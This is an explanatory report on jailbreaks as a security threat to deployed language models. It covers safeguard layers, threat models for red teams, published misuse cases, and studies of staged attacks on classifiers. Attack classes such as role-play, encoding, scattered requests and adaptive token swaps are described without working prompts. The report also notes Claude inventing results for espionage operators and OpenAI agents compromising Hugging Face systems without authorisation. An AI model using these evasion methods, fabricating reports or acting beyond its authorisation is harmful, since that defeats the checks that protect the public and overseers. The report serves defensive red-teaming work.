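# Jailbreaks as security threats to deployed language models: threat models and meaningful red-team results

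## Jailbreaks and the defences they get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards and obtains help the model should refuse. A safeguard is any measure against misuse of a deployed model. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, run separate AI systems that block such requests, monitor usage and limit who gets access. Anyone who can prompt a deployed model can attempt a jailbreak, because it requires no access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its training data or the system's internals (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*).

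### What counts as a jailbreak

*SoK*, a survey of the research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), defines a successful jailbreak formally. The attacker applies a transformation T to a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, and the model's answer to the rewritten request is M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true, where the judge is the person or system that decides whether the answer fulfils the request. The judge compares the answer with the original request rather than the rewritten one, because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. This definition excludes requests that the model would have answered anyway, and disguised requests that get only an evasive or useless answer. It depends heavily on the judge, which can only return true or false.

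In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. The programmer Simon Willison defines prompt injection as an attack on applications built on top of language models. He describes a 2024 demonstration in which text on a web page told a version of Claude that can operate a computer to download a program and run it. Usage of the two terms is not settled. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* treats prompt injection as overriding a developer's instructions and jailbreaking as bypassing safety mechanisms, but accepts that both can lead to the same harms. The security vendor Pillar Security notes that two standard threat catalogues, OWASP's top ten for language models and MITRE ATLAS, list jailbreaking under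 prompt injection. Readers of security statistics therefore have to check which of the two a figure covers.

Revealing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, is a separate matter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not try to prevent it and publishes its system prompts itself. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what was allegedly the system prompt of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new model, along with screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Developers have an interest in defining jailbreaks narrowly, and this definition depends largely on what counts as "meaningful".

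Finally, a model can do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two separate pathways to serious cyber harm. In an example of the second from earlier that year, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test, though nobody had jailbroken them.

### One request through a deployed system

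Suppose someone asks a commercial model to help write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files for extortion. The order and number of safeguards differ between developers, but the request will typically meet most of the following.

The first defences are account and access checks, which assess the user more than the prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed. OpenAI makes its models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. These checks help because a security tester and a criminal may type the same prompt, which can't show that only the tester has permission to attack the system. But a new account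 has no history to judge, and an attacker can gain access to a vetted one.

An input classifier then reads the prompt. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests or answers. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones, so Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary to catch some requests that are probably harmless, a zone that Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the "safety margin". When Fable 5 launched, blocked requests went to a weaker model instead, which according to Anthropic happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some users were heavily affected, because almost all biology questions triggered the classifier at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained version cut those diversions by about 85%. An input classifier should block a plainly worded request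 for ransomware. But it reads only the prompt, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through innocent-looking material and leave the model to reassemble them.

If the prompt gets through, the next defence is the model's own refusal training. The model takes the whole conversation as input, so it can respond to context as well as keywords. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Training a model to be helpful works against training it to refuse. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of persuasive framing to models' general tendency to follow instructions. Dual-use subjects, which have both legitimate and harmful applications, are harder still, because a capable adversary can make a dangerous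 task look like ordinary research.

A monitor can check a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token (a word or fragment of a word), while the model composes its answer. The usual tool is a probe, a very small classifier that takes those numbers as input. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters for Reflection AI's model Beam. It updates a running summary of the conversation at every token and raises an alert when its harm score crosses a threshold. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model given the text. In a replay of earlier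 attacks on Beam, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

These results are strong, but the replayed attacks were not developed to evade the probe, and the lower figure counts an attack as blocked even if the alert came only at the end of the answer. A language model also labelled the passages and skipped those it could not clearly classify, so the probe probably performs worse on borderline requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind's account of detecting cyberattack requests, reports that probes trained on short inputs did not generalise to long ones. Some developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI does this for Astra, mainly to catch unauthorised actions by the model itself.

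An output classifier reads the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paper paired one with an input classifier, so that each covered gaps in the other. But the output classifier read only the answer, and attackers got the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocuous words, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious breaks of the older pair in 695,000 queries and 2 breaks of the exchange classifier in 226,000. That is about half the rate, although two breaks are too few to estimate a rate reliably. SC Media reported that for Fable 5, a screen of the model's activations picks out suspicious traffic and a classifier makes the final decision.

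Review after the fact is the last layer of defence. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests, each of which may look innocent. OpenAI also runs offline detection and acts against the threats it finds. A developer that detects an attack this way can close the account, but by then the user has the answer. Someone who spreads the work over several accounts or several companies' models also leaves each reviewer with only a fragment of it.

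Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. No layer has to be perfect as long as the layers fail on different inputs, because a single attack has to get past all of them.

### The main classes of attack

In role-play framing, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character, or within a fiction, supposedly exempt from its usual rules. Encoding puts the request or the answer into a cipher, an unusual format or a less common language that the model can follow but its safeguards handle badly. Multi-turn escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. Automated search uses software, often another language model, to generate variations, test them against the target and refine the most promising ones.

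Real attacks often combine these. Xu and colleagues use a finer scheme of seven classes and find that most published methods need only ordinary access to the model's inputs and outputs. Automation lets attackers keep trying with little effort. The automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built to produce training data succeeded on 84 of 100 harmful cyber objectives on Beam within 256 queries each, although the defences stayed fixed during the attacks.

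### Some words from security

An asset is something worth protecting, and an adversary is a person or group that might harm it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could use, an exploit is a working method of using it, and an incident is an event in which a breach or harm occurs. For example, an input classifier has a vulnerability if it cannot recognise a request in scattered pieces. A prompt that takes advantage of this is an exploit, and a criminal's attack on a hospital with the resulting code is an incident. The asset is the hospital's network, which the developer has no control over. In discussions of cyber misuse, "vulnerability" can also mean a flaw in other people's software that a jailbroken model helps to find.

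A red team plays the adversary to find weaknesses before a real one does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2025) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which the red team stood in for the Soviet Union. The paper compares ordinary evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering new bugs and writing tests for them.

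### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

The security vocabulary fits jailbreaks imperfectly, partly because their success is a matter of probability. A language model usually picks each token by weighted chance, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it fully on the next. An attacker can exploit this by trying again. It also complicates testing, because an attack with a high measured success rate may not reproduce consistently, as Xu and colleagues warn.

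Fixes for jailbreaks are also partial. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting the faulty code, but a model's developer has to retrain a classifier or the model itself, which moves a statistical boundary. A new classifier that Anthropic trained against one reported technique in June 2026 blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. It acknowledges that all software has vulnerabilities too, but considers those generally easier to find and patch.

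The largest difference is that a flaw in a bank's server can expose customers' money directly, while a jailbroken chatbot produces text, and the harm depends on what the user does with it. Jailbreaking may also make the text less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions and found that two attacks based on scattering and disguise cut its accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. They found this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggested that other attacks might weaken the model's abilities less. A jailbroken model can also cause harm more directly when it operates as an agent, with tools to run commands and change files, because it can then carry out some of the steps itself.

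### From curiosity to security problem

In 2023 jailbreaking was largely a hobby. People traded prompts on Reddit and on dedicated websites, and simple role-play worked on widely used models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. In interviews from that year, summarised by Verma and colleagues, the main motives included curiosity, fun, concern about the technology and professional interest. By June 2024 a new technique could appear as a security finding, as when Russinovich (2024) described one on Microsoft's security blog in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*.

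Jailbreaks became a more serious concern as developers judged their models to be more capable. Anthropic designed its 2025 classifiers around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It was particularly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that each work across most harmful requests in a domain. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and in September it placed Astra in its top category, "Critical", for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic judged in August that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. By then, a single reported jailbreak had led to the model's suspension for almost three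 weeks. Anthropic has since said that it is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of its channels for reporting jailbreaks, and OpenAI has its own 24-hour response programme.

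## Writing the threat model: who attacks, with what means, to do what

A threat model specifies who attacks, what they want, what they can do and what the defender is protecting. Without one, a red team's result is hard to interpret. If a tester gets a model to explain how a banned toxin works, that may matter a great deal to a developer worried about one kind of user and hardly at all to one worried about another. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, list some of the questions to settle: what the attackers want the model to do and why, how many of them there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are dealing with, and whether they can query it repeatedly.

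### The harm to prevent

A threat model should start with the harm, because the harm determines which attackers are worth considering. Categories such as "biology" and "hacking" are too vague to test. Wang and colleagues point out that public libraries and Wikipedia hold plenty of information that safety policies forbid, and that a tool for novelists might reasonably produce content that a maths tutor for children should not. They want objectives specific enough that a researcher can recognise a breach. Verma and colleagues suggest developers' usage policies as a starting point. They also separate risks that people define differently from risks on which nearly everyone agrees. Some people think a model may answer a question about how bombs work, for example, but hardly anyone defends leaking private data. Where people disagree, the threat model has to define what counts as a breach.

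Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, describes two cases that show how much depends on this choice. Researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to redesign toxins and to build an atlas of venom molecules, work that could lead to painkillers or paralysing agents. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of it through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and these were specialists working on new compounds. A red team that got the same answers would not have found a fault in the classifier as specified, though it might have had a good argument against the specification.

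### The actor, and two kinds of skill

A curious user tests a model's limits for fun and usually does nothing with the answers. A lone novice wants to cause serious harm but lacks the training. A criminal group wants money and will take the easiest route, so a safeguard that makes misusing one model slow and unreliable may be enough to send the group elsewhere. A state team has specialists and can keep going for months. Verma and colleagues add the hostile journalist, who only wants an embarrassing answer to print. A developer worried about bad press should probably concentrate on handwritten jailbreaks, which anyone can type.

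Skilled jailbreakers are an awkward case because they may have no harmful aim but can publish techniques that others use. Verma and colleagues cite a study that collected 6,847 prompts from four public platforms in the six months to May 2023. One well-known role-play prompt, "Do Anything Now", began as a Reddit post and later inspired automated attacks.

A threat model should therefore treat skill in the harmful field separately from skill at prompting models. A virologist may not know how to get past a classifier, and an expert jailbreaker may be unable to tell whether the answer would work in a laboratory. But attackers can get the skill they lack from someone else. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The researchers did not need to know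 how to evade restrictions, because the platform's developers disguised where the traffic came from and built a mechanism to send refused requests to another company's model. A red team of biologists with no experience of jailbreaking would have underestimated what these users could do.

### Access

Verma and colleagues organise attacks by the attacker's point of access. The lowest level is an application's text box. The next is the API, which lets programs send requests to a model, so an attacker can automate attempts and adjust settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. Above that are the documents and web pages the model reads, then the model's internals, and finally its training. They class an attack by the most access it needs at any stage, so a prompt that an attacker found through a long search on a model whose weights they held counts as a high-access attack, even if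 they then paste it into a chat window.

This scheme helps a developer decide where to put defences and whom to recruit. Journalists and lawyers can test the text box, while automated attacks require programmers. The scheme is less helpful for telling attackers apart, since a teenager and an intelligence agency may well use the same text box. Verma and colleagues also expect attacks that need a model's internals to come mostly from insiders and states, but this holds only for models whose weights are secret, since anyone can download an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker who has the weights will simply fine-tune the model (train it a little further), which is usually enough to break its safeguards. An elaborate prompt that jailbreaks a downloadable model is therefore weak evidence about that model's security in practice, though it may help a developer who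 plans to offer the model only through an API.

The threat model should also specify the channel, because the channel determines which safeguards apply. The virologists' platform used Claude through a service that retained no data, which left Anthropic with little to review afterwards.

### Money, time and accounts

Wang and colleagues say that tests of closed models should limit the number of queries, since a real developer can ban users and patch weaknesses during an attack. This is reasonable, but a ban only hurts an attacker who can't easily get another account. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 ran the campaign for a month using only stolen API keys, which let a program use a paying customer's account. The activist rotated the keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the virologists'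 platform, but its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

Besides the attacker's assumed budget, a developer should state how many accounts the attacker has, how quickly the attacker can replace one, and who pays for the computing.

### Knowledge of the defence

An attacker may know everything about a defence, including the model's weights, or nothing. Security engineers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to language models. A defence that holds only because the testers did not know how it worked may fail as soon as somebody finds out.

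Attackers can learn a lot from failed attempts. Google described an attacker who asked its model Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini refused, but it gave a useful answer when the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition. The attacker relied on the same pretext for several weeks. The developers of the virologists' platform were more systematic. They wrote an automated check that sent prompts Claude would normally reject and failed if any of them reached Claude instead of a more permissive model.

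An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the particular defence behaves. It seems safe to assume that any persistent attacker knows at least which requests get through. Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence is stricter, and protects the developer if its details leak.

### The counterfactual baseline

The counterfactual baseline is what the attacker could do without the jailbreak, using search engines, other models or ordinary tools. Verma and colleagues note that for some requests it is important to measure only the harm a model adds beyond what an online search would find. If a jailbroken model recites a passage from a standard textbook, the safeguard has failed but the attacker has gained almost nothing.

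The baseline depends on the attacker. A clear explanation of a common laboratory method could save a novice months, but a virologist would probably already know it. The baseline also changes over time, because once a freely downloadable model can give an answer, blocking that answer in a commercial model achieves less.

In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude seems to have contributed little to a worrying research programme. A researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments with Claude on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and the company estimated that these gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The researcher's baseline capability was also high, since they already worked in a credible institution and probably had access to virus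 samples.

Testers should compare labour as well as information. Anthropic describes the hacking in its 2026 report as familiar in kind, relying on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. The main change was that individuals could now run campaigns that would previously have needed a team. Testers who ask only whether the attacker could have found the same information online will miss nearly all of this change. Anthropic therefore judges how much AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth. These judgements are estimates, because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI for comparison.

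### Two attackers, two tests

Consider a novice who wants help making a biological weapon, and an expert who wants working exploit code for one particular program.

The novice needs many correct answers in a row and cannot tell which ones are wrong. Suppose the work takes ten steps and the jailbroken model gets each one right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the probability per step is 0.5, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Real errors are not independent, and the novice might notice some of them. But errors still compound across steps, so the loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured in a jailbroken Claude Opus 4 would be a serious obstacle for this attacker.

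A test of the novice threat therefore has to cover the whole chain of steps. The red team should look for a universal jailbreak that an untrained person could copy, because someone who has to invent a new trick for every question will probably give up. Specialists then have to check whether the answers are correct and complete. The natural comparison is with a similar novice who has textbooks and a search engine. A single alarming answer or a single refusal is weak evidence of whether the model is dangerous in a novice's hands.

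The expert can test code by running it. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who set up Claude to write exploits for network equipment, try them on laboratory copies of the product and revise them until one succeeded. Such an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Failed attempts may also contain useful ideas.

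An expert may need only a narrow jailbreak, one that unlocks a specific behaviour and little else. The red team needs security specialists who can make many attempts, divide the work between sessions and test the results on an isolated copy of the target. The baseline is what the same specialists achieve with their normal tools in the same number of hours. The test should also include requests from legitimate security researchers, because a safeguard that blocks all of them would be hard to accept.

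### An example of a complete statement

The statement below is invented and its numbers are only illustrative. It is for a publicly available model that can write and run code.

> We are protecting the networks and data of outside organisations, and we want to prevent data theft for extortion that our model made possible or much faster. The attackers are up to five criminals who have broken into companies before with bought passwords and published hacking tools, but who cannot write new exploits. They are competent at prompting. They copy jailbreaks from public forums and adapt them, lie about who they are, and spread a job over several sessions. They use the model as ordinary customers do, through the chat interface, the API or the coding tool, and do not have the weights or any help from our staff. They have three months, $20,000 and 30 accounts, some of which run on keys stolen from other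 customers, and they can replace a banned account in two days. They have read everything we have published about our safeguards and can see which requests fail, but they do not know our classifiers' thresholds. Without our model, they would use search engines, the same hacking tools and the best model they could download for free. Our safeguards fail if a red team with these means copies the customer database from our simulated company network in less than half the time that a comparable team needs without our model. This statement does not cover state agencies, disloyal employees, instructions that outsiders plant in web pages, or harmful actions that the model takes without a malicious user.

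Small changes to this statement would change the test considerably. Without the stolen keys and replacement accounts, the red team would have to stop after its first few bans. If the criminals could write their own exploits, the comparison team would also be faster, and the same jailbreak might no longer count as a failure. The threshold of half the time is a judgement, and the developer should be prepared to defend it. The last paragraph is needed because a good result would not show that the model could withstand a state agency.

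### How realistic the attacker has to be

Academic research on jailbreaks often leaves much of this unstated, and researchers disagree about how closely a test should imitate a real attack.

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argue for realistic testing. They distinguish a model from a product, which is an application people use, and from a system, which also includes the monitoring, staff and users around the product. They want red teams to test products against the product's own safety specification, and they cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations which found that most tested the model and ignored its deployment. They also favour long conversations over single messages, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks have remained highly vulnerable to longer ones. Finally, they ask researchers to report how their tests differ from real attacks. Red teamers differ from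 real attackers in skill, money and motivation, and a model may detect that a test is implausible and comply anyway.

A developer with lax rules will easily pass a test based on those rules. Wang and colleagues recommend that red teams also look for harms outside the specification. This helps only if the testers have an idea of harm that is independent of the developer's.

Schwinn and colleagues are more worried about measurement. They fear that language-model research is repeating the history of image recognition, where an attacker could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it very slightly. Researchers proposed many defences, and others later broke most of them, often with methods that already existed when the defence came out. Adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 published defences. This happened even though the field had a clear definition of what it was measuring:

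δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over all x′ in C(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d measures the difference between two outputs. δ*(x) is the largest change in output the attacker can cause. For images, C(x) might contain every picture whose pixels stay within a fixed distance of the original, and d can record whether the label changed. With a language model, the attacker can write anything, so C(x) has no natural boundary, and computing d requires someone to judge how harmful a text is.

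Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose smaller problems with clear answers, such as making a model use particular slurs or reveal a key it was trained to withhold unless given a secret input. They prefer open models because a company can change a closed one without notice. The main objection, which they also discuss, is that such exercises may drift away from real threats. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was once enough to jailbreak most leading models, and people discovered this by hand rather than with an automated benchmark. Their view that automated attacks are weak compared with human jailbreakers is now dated, since the automated attacker that Alfano and colleagues built in 2026 succeeded on most of its objectives.

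A hidden-key test is a good way to compare two attack algorithms. But a developer deciding whether to release a product needs something much closer to what Wang and colleagues describe, and should not treat a good score on the hidden-key test as a substitute.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, try to keep the comparison fair while adding limits that a real attacker might face. They track the attacker's total computation, and they require prompts to look reasonably like natural text. To measure the latter, they counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. The probability that token b follows token a is:

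P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a)

They then take every run of eight tokens in a prompt and calculate its perplexity, a measure of how unusual the pairs are:

perplexity = (1/P(w2 | w1) × 1/P(w3 | w2) × … × 1/P(w8 | w7))^(1/7)

The threat model excludes prompts that score above a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text stays below, on the grounds that a provider can filter out gibberish with little compute. NVIDIA recommends this kind of check for deployed products.

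Boreiko and colleagues tried five attacks on ten open models, all small by current standards. The strongest attack swaps tokens at random and keeps the changes that help. Without the filter, it succeeded on an average of 89% of harmful requests. The filter stopped almost all of these prompts, but when the researchers adapted the attack to choose only common pairs of tokens, its success rate recovered to 82%. Testing only the original attacks would have made the filter look much more effective than it was, a mistake that Schwinn and colleagues warn about. An attack that used another language model to write fluent prompts succeeded only 13% of the time, with or without the filter. A stricter filter, which rejected 5% of ordinary text, held the strongest attack to roughly 25% on one model, but few providers would want to turn away that many customers. Even the lenient filter rejected 69% of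 the test requests when they were translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

### What real attackers did

Limits on fluency and computation do not seem to have constrained the attackers in published misuse cases. They mostly wrote plausible prose, which would pass a fluency filter, and some used other people's API keys.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it considers Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude against about 30 organisations. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be doing defensive testing. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical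 work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

The false pretext in this case was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense because it got Claude to provide help it should have refused. Splitting the task is harder to classify. If each request is one the model should normally answer, no single exchange counts as a successful attack, and a red team that scores prompts one at a time will miss the attack as a whole.

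A group in northern Yemen developing guided rockets combined the two methods, hiding the purpose of its software and spreading the work over many sessions. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. A Chinese user drafting a proposal for an anti-torpedo system posed as an American defence manufacturer. In a Russian purchasing operation that evaded European trade controls, the individual requests were so mundane (price quotes, tender documents, supplier searches) that safeguards had little to block.

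Some users did not need a jailbreak. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for a customer of an unauthorised reseller, proposing research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block it, because the proposed work was dual-use and focused on weakening the virus.

The criminal and political hacking often had serious results. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. Starting with one stolen developer credential, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Google has reported that an attacker had a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that Google believes was developed with help from AI. The attacker planned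 to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware. The 6.5% that had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network had the highest risk scores. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their score, which is a reason not to build a cyber threat model around elite hackers alone. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may account for part of the increase.

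Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published that November, reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. By May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use.

### What the misuse reports cannot see

These reports cover only attackers whom a company caught. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. A developer therefore cannot learn from either set how common an attack is or how often safeguards fail.

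Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic could observe what the espionage group did with Claude but not what it did with other models. Google has a wider view in some respects, because it combines evidence from Gemini with investigations at organisations that attackers have broken into. Intentions are even harder to establish. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm, and it could not verify the funding that a Russian drone team said it had received. Anthropic also has commercial and policy interests in how readers interpret these cases. It uses the cases to argue for keeping customer data and for restricting advanced biology to trusted users. Those policies may well be right, but they would also suit its existing approach.

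Anthropic's 2026 report contains little evidence about attacks on the strongest safeguards. Apart from one case of somebody copying a model's abilities, all the misuse it describes involved models below Anthropic's Fable and Mythos classes. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or Anthropic may have missed some. Fable 5 had also been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

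Anthropic's five biology cases also include no lone novice seeking a biological weapon. All five concern working scientists, most of them with links to state institutions or programmes. It is still reasonable to plan for the novice, since classifiers may stop such people early and a blocked beginner would be unlikely to make a notable case study. But the evidence for that threat comes mainly from tests of model capabilities, while the evidence for threats from criminals and state teams comes from their past actions.

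## Choosing the system to test and deciding what counts as success

Once a red team knows which attacker to imitate, it must decide what to attack, what kind of answer counts as a success, and how many different requests a technique must work on to be a concern. These decisions can matter as much as the attacks. Two teams could send the same prompts to the same company's model and reach opposite conclusions because one left out the classifiers or counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success.

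### The bare model or the deployed system

A red team can attack the bare model, protected only by its own refusal training, or the deployed system, which adds classifiers, monitoring and account checks. Testing the bare model takes fewer resources and is easier to repeat. It also shows the developer what an attacker would get if the outer safeguards failed. For an open-weight model it is often the only sensible test, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers. But customers of a commercial product can use the model only through the deployed system, so a high success rate against the bare model may greatly exaggerate what they could do.

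Outside testers usually get something in between. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, gives participants a free test version with the same model and classifiers as the company's most advanced product. Participants have permission to attack it, so we can learn little from their results about how quickly Anthropic would notice and ban a criminal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, 2026) tested commercial models by sending attacks through the developers' APIs, so each prompt was subject to whatever safeguards the developer had installed. It gave the models no tools and did not run them as agents, so its results cover requests for malware but not requests to break into a network and copy its files.

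The model's settings are also part of the system being tested. Timm and colleagues observe that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, so they ran most models at or near the highest reasoning level. This is a fair way to compare developers' best efforts, but a real attacker will use whichever setting works, so a developer that sells a faster mode with less reasoning needs to test that mode as well.

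Some systems also switch models partway through. Anthropic notifies Fable 5 users when a blocked request goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A red team has to watch for these switches, because help from Opus 4.8 does not show that anyone got past Fable 5's safeguards.

### Attacking the layers in turn

The case for defence in depth depends on the layers failing on different inputs. Suppose an input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, the model answers 20% of those it receives, and an output classifier misses 10% of the harmful answers. If these failures are independent, only 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 of the harmful requests succeed, or one in 500. But an attacker can look for a weakness in each layer and combine them, in which case multiplying these rates no longer gives the attacker's success rate.

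McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tried this on a system they had assembled from open models. An input classifier scored each request, the model Qwen3-14B answered it, and an output classifier scored the answer. The user received the answer only if both scores were low enough:

f_in(q) < t_in and f_out(m(q)) < t_out

Here q is the request, m(q) is the model's answer, f_in and f_out are the harm scores from the two classifiers, and t_in and t_out are the thresholds for blocking. The researchers compared several ready-made safety classifiers with Gemma 2, a general-purpose model they had given instructions and a few examples. Gemma 2, the simpler option, did best. They set the thresholds so that every system refused 15% of harmless requests, which is more than most businesses would tolerate, so the conditions favoured the defender. They also counted an attack as successful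 only if the judge gave the answer its highest harmfulness rating.

They began with three standard attacks that were not designed to get past classifiers. The most effective one rewrites a request to make it more persuasive, and they tried up to 40 versions of each request. Against the system with Gemma 2 classifiers, its success rate was 0% on ClearHarm, a set of very harmful requests with no obvious legitimate use, so a developer who stopped testing there would have reported a perfect score.

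The staged attack kept the persuasive rewriting and added material developed to get past each classifier. It succeeded on 71% of the same requests. The attacker could not see inside the system but could tell which layer had blocked a request, and developing the attack took 507 chip-hours on H100s. In a second experiment, the attacker could not tell which layer had blocked a request. McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on a substitute system with different classifiers and then transferred it to the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time. This took only 15 chip-hours. A monitoring team would also find this attack harder to notice, because most of the failed attempts happen on the attacker's own computers.

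Both figures probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. The 71% comes from the best of four combinations. For the transferred attack, the researchers chose the most promising material by checking it against the target's individual classifiers, which a real outsider could not do. The target was also simpler than many commercial systems. Its output classifier ran only after the answer was complete, and McKenzie and colleagues say the transferred attack would have failed against a classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it. But they also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components, so the general approach is not limited to small open models.

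The layers did give some protection. Even the best staged attack succeeded less often than plain persuasive rewriting did against the model with no classifiers. The material aimed at the classifiers seems to have distracted the model, making some answers less helpful or off topic. Success also varied a good deal among the four combinations, although every part had worked when the researchers tried it alone.

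Results for separate layers are therefore a poor guide to the security of the whole system. Multiplying their failure rates can greatly overstate its security, while listing successful attacks on individual layers can understate it, because those attacks may interfere with each other. Testing each layer is still a good way to find weaknesses, but the red team then has to combine what it finds and count only the attacks that get a harmful answer out of the complete system.

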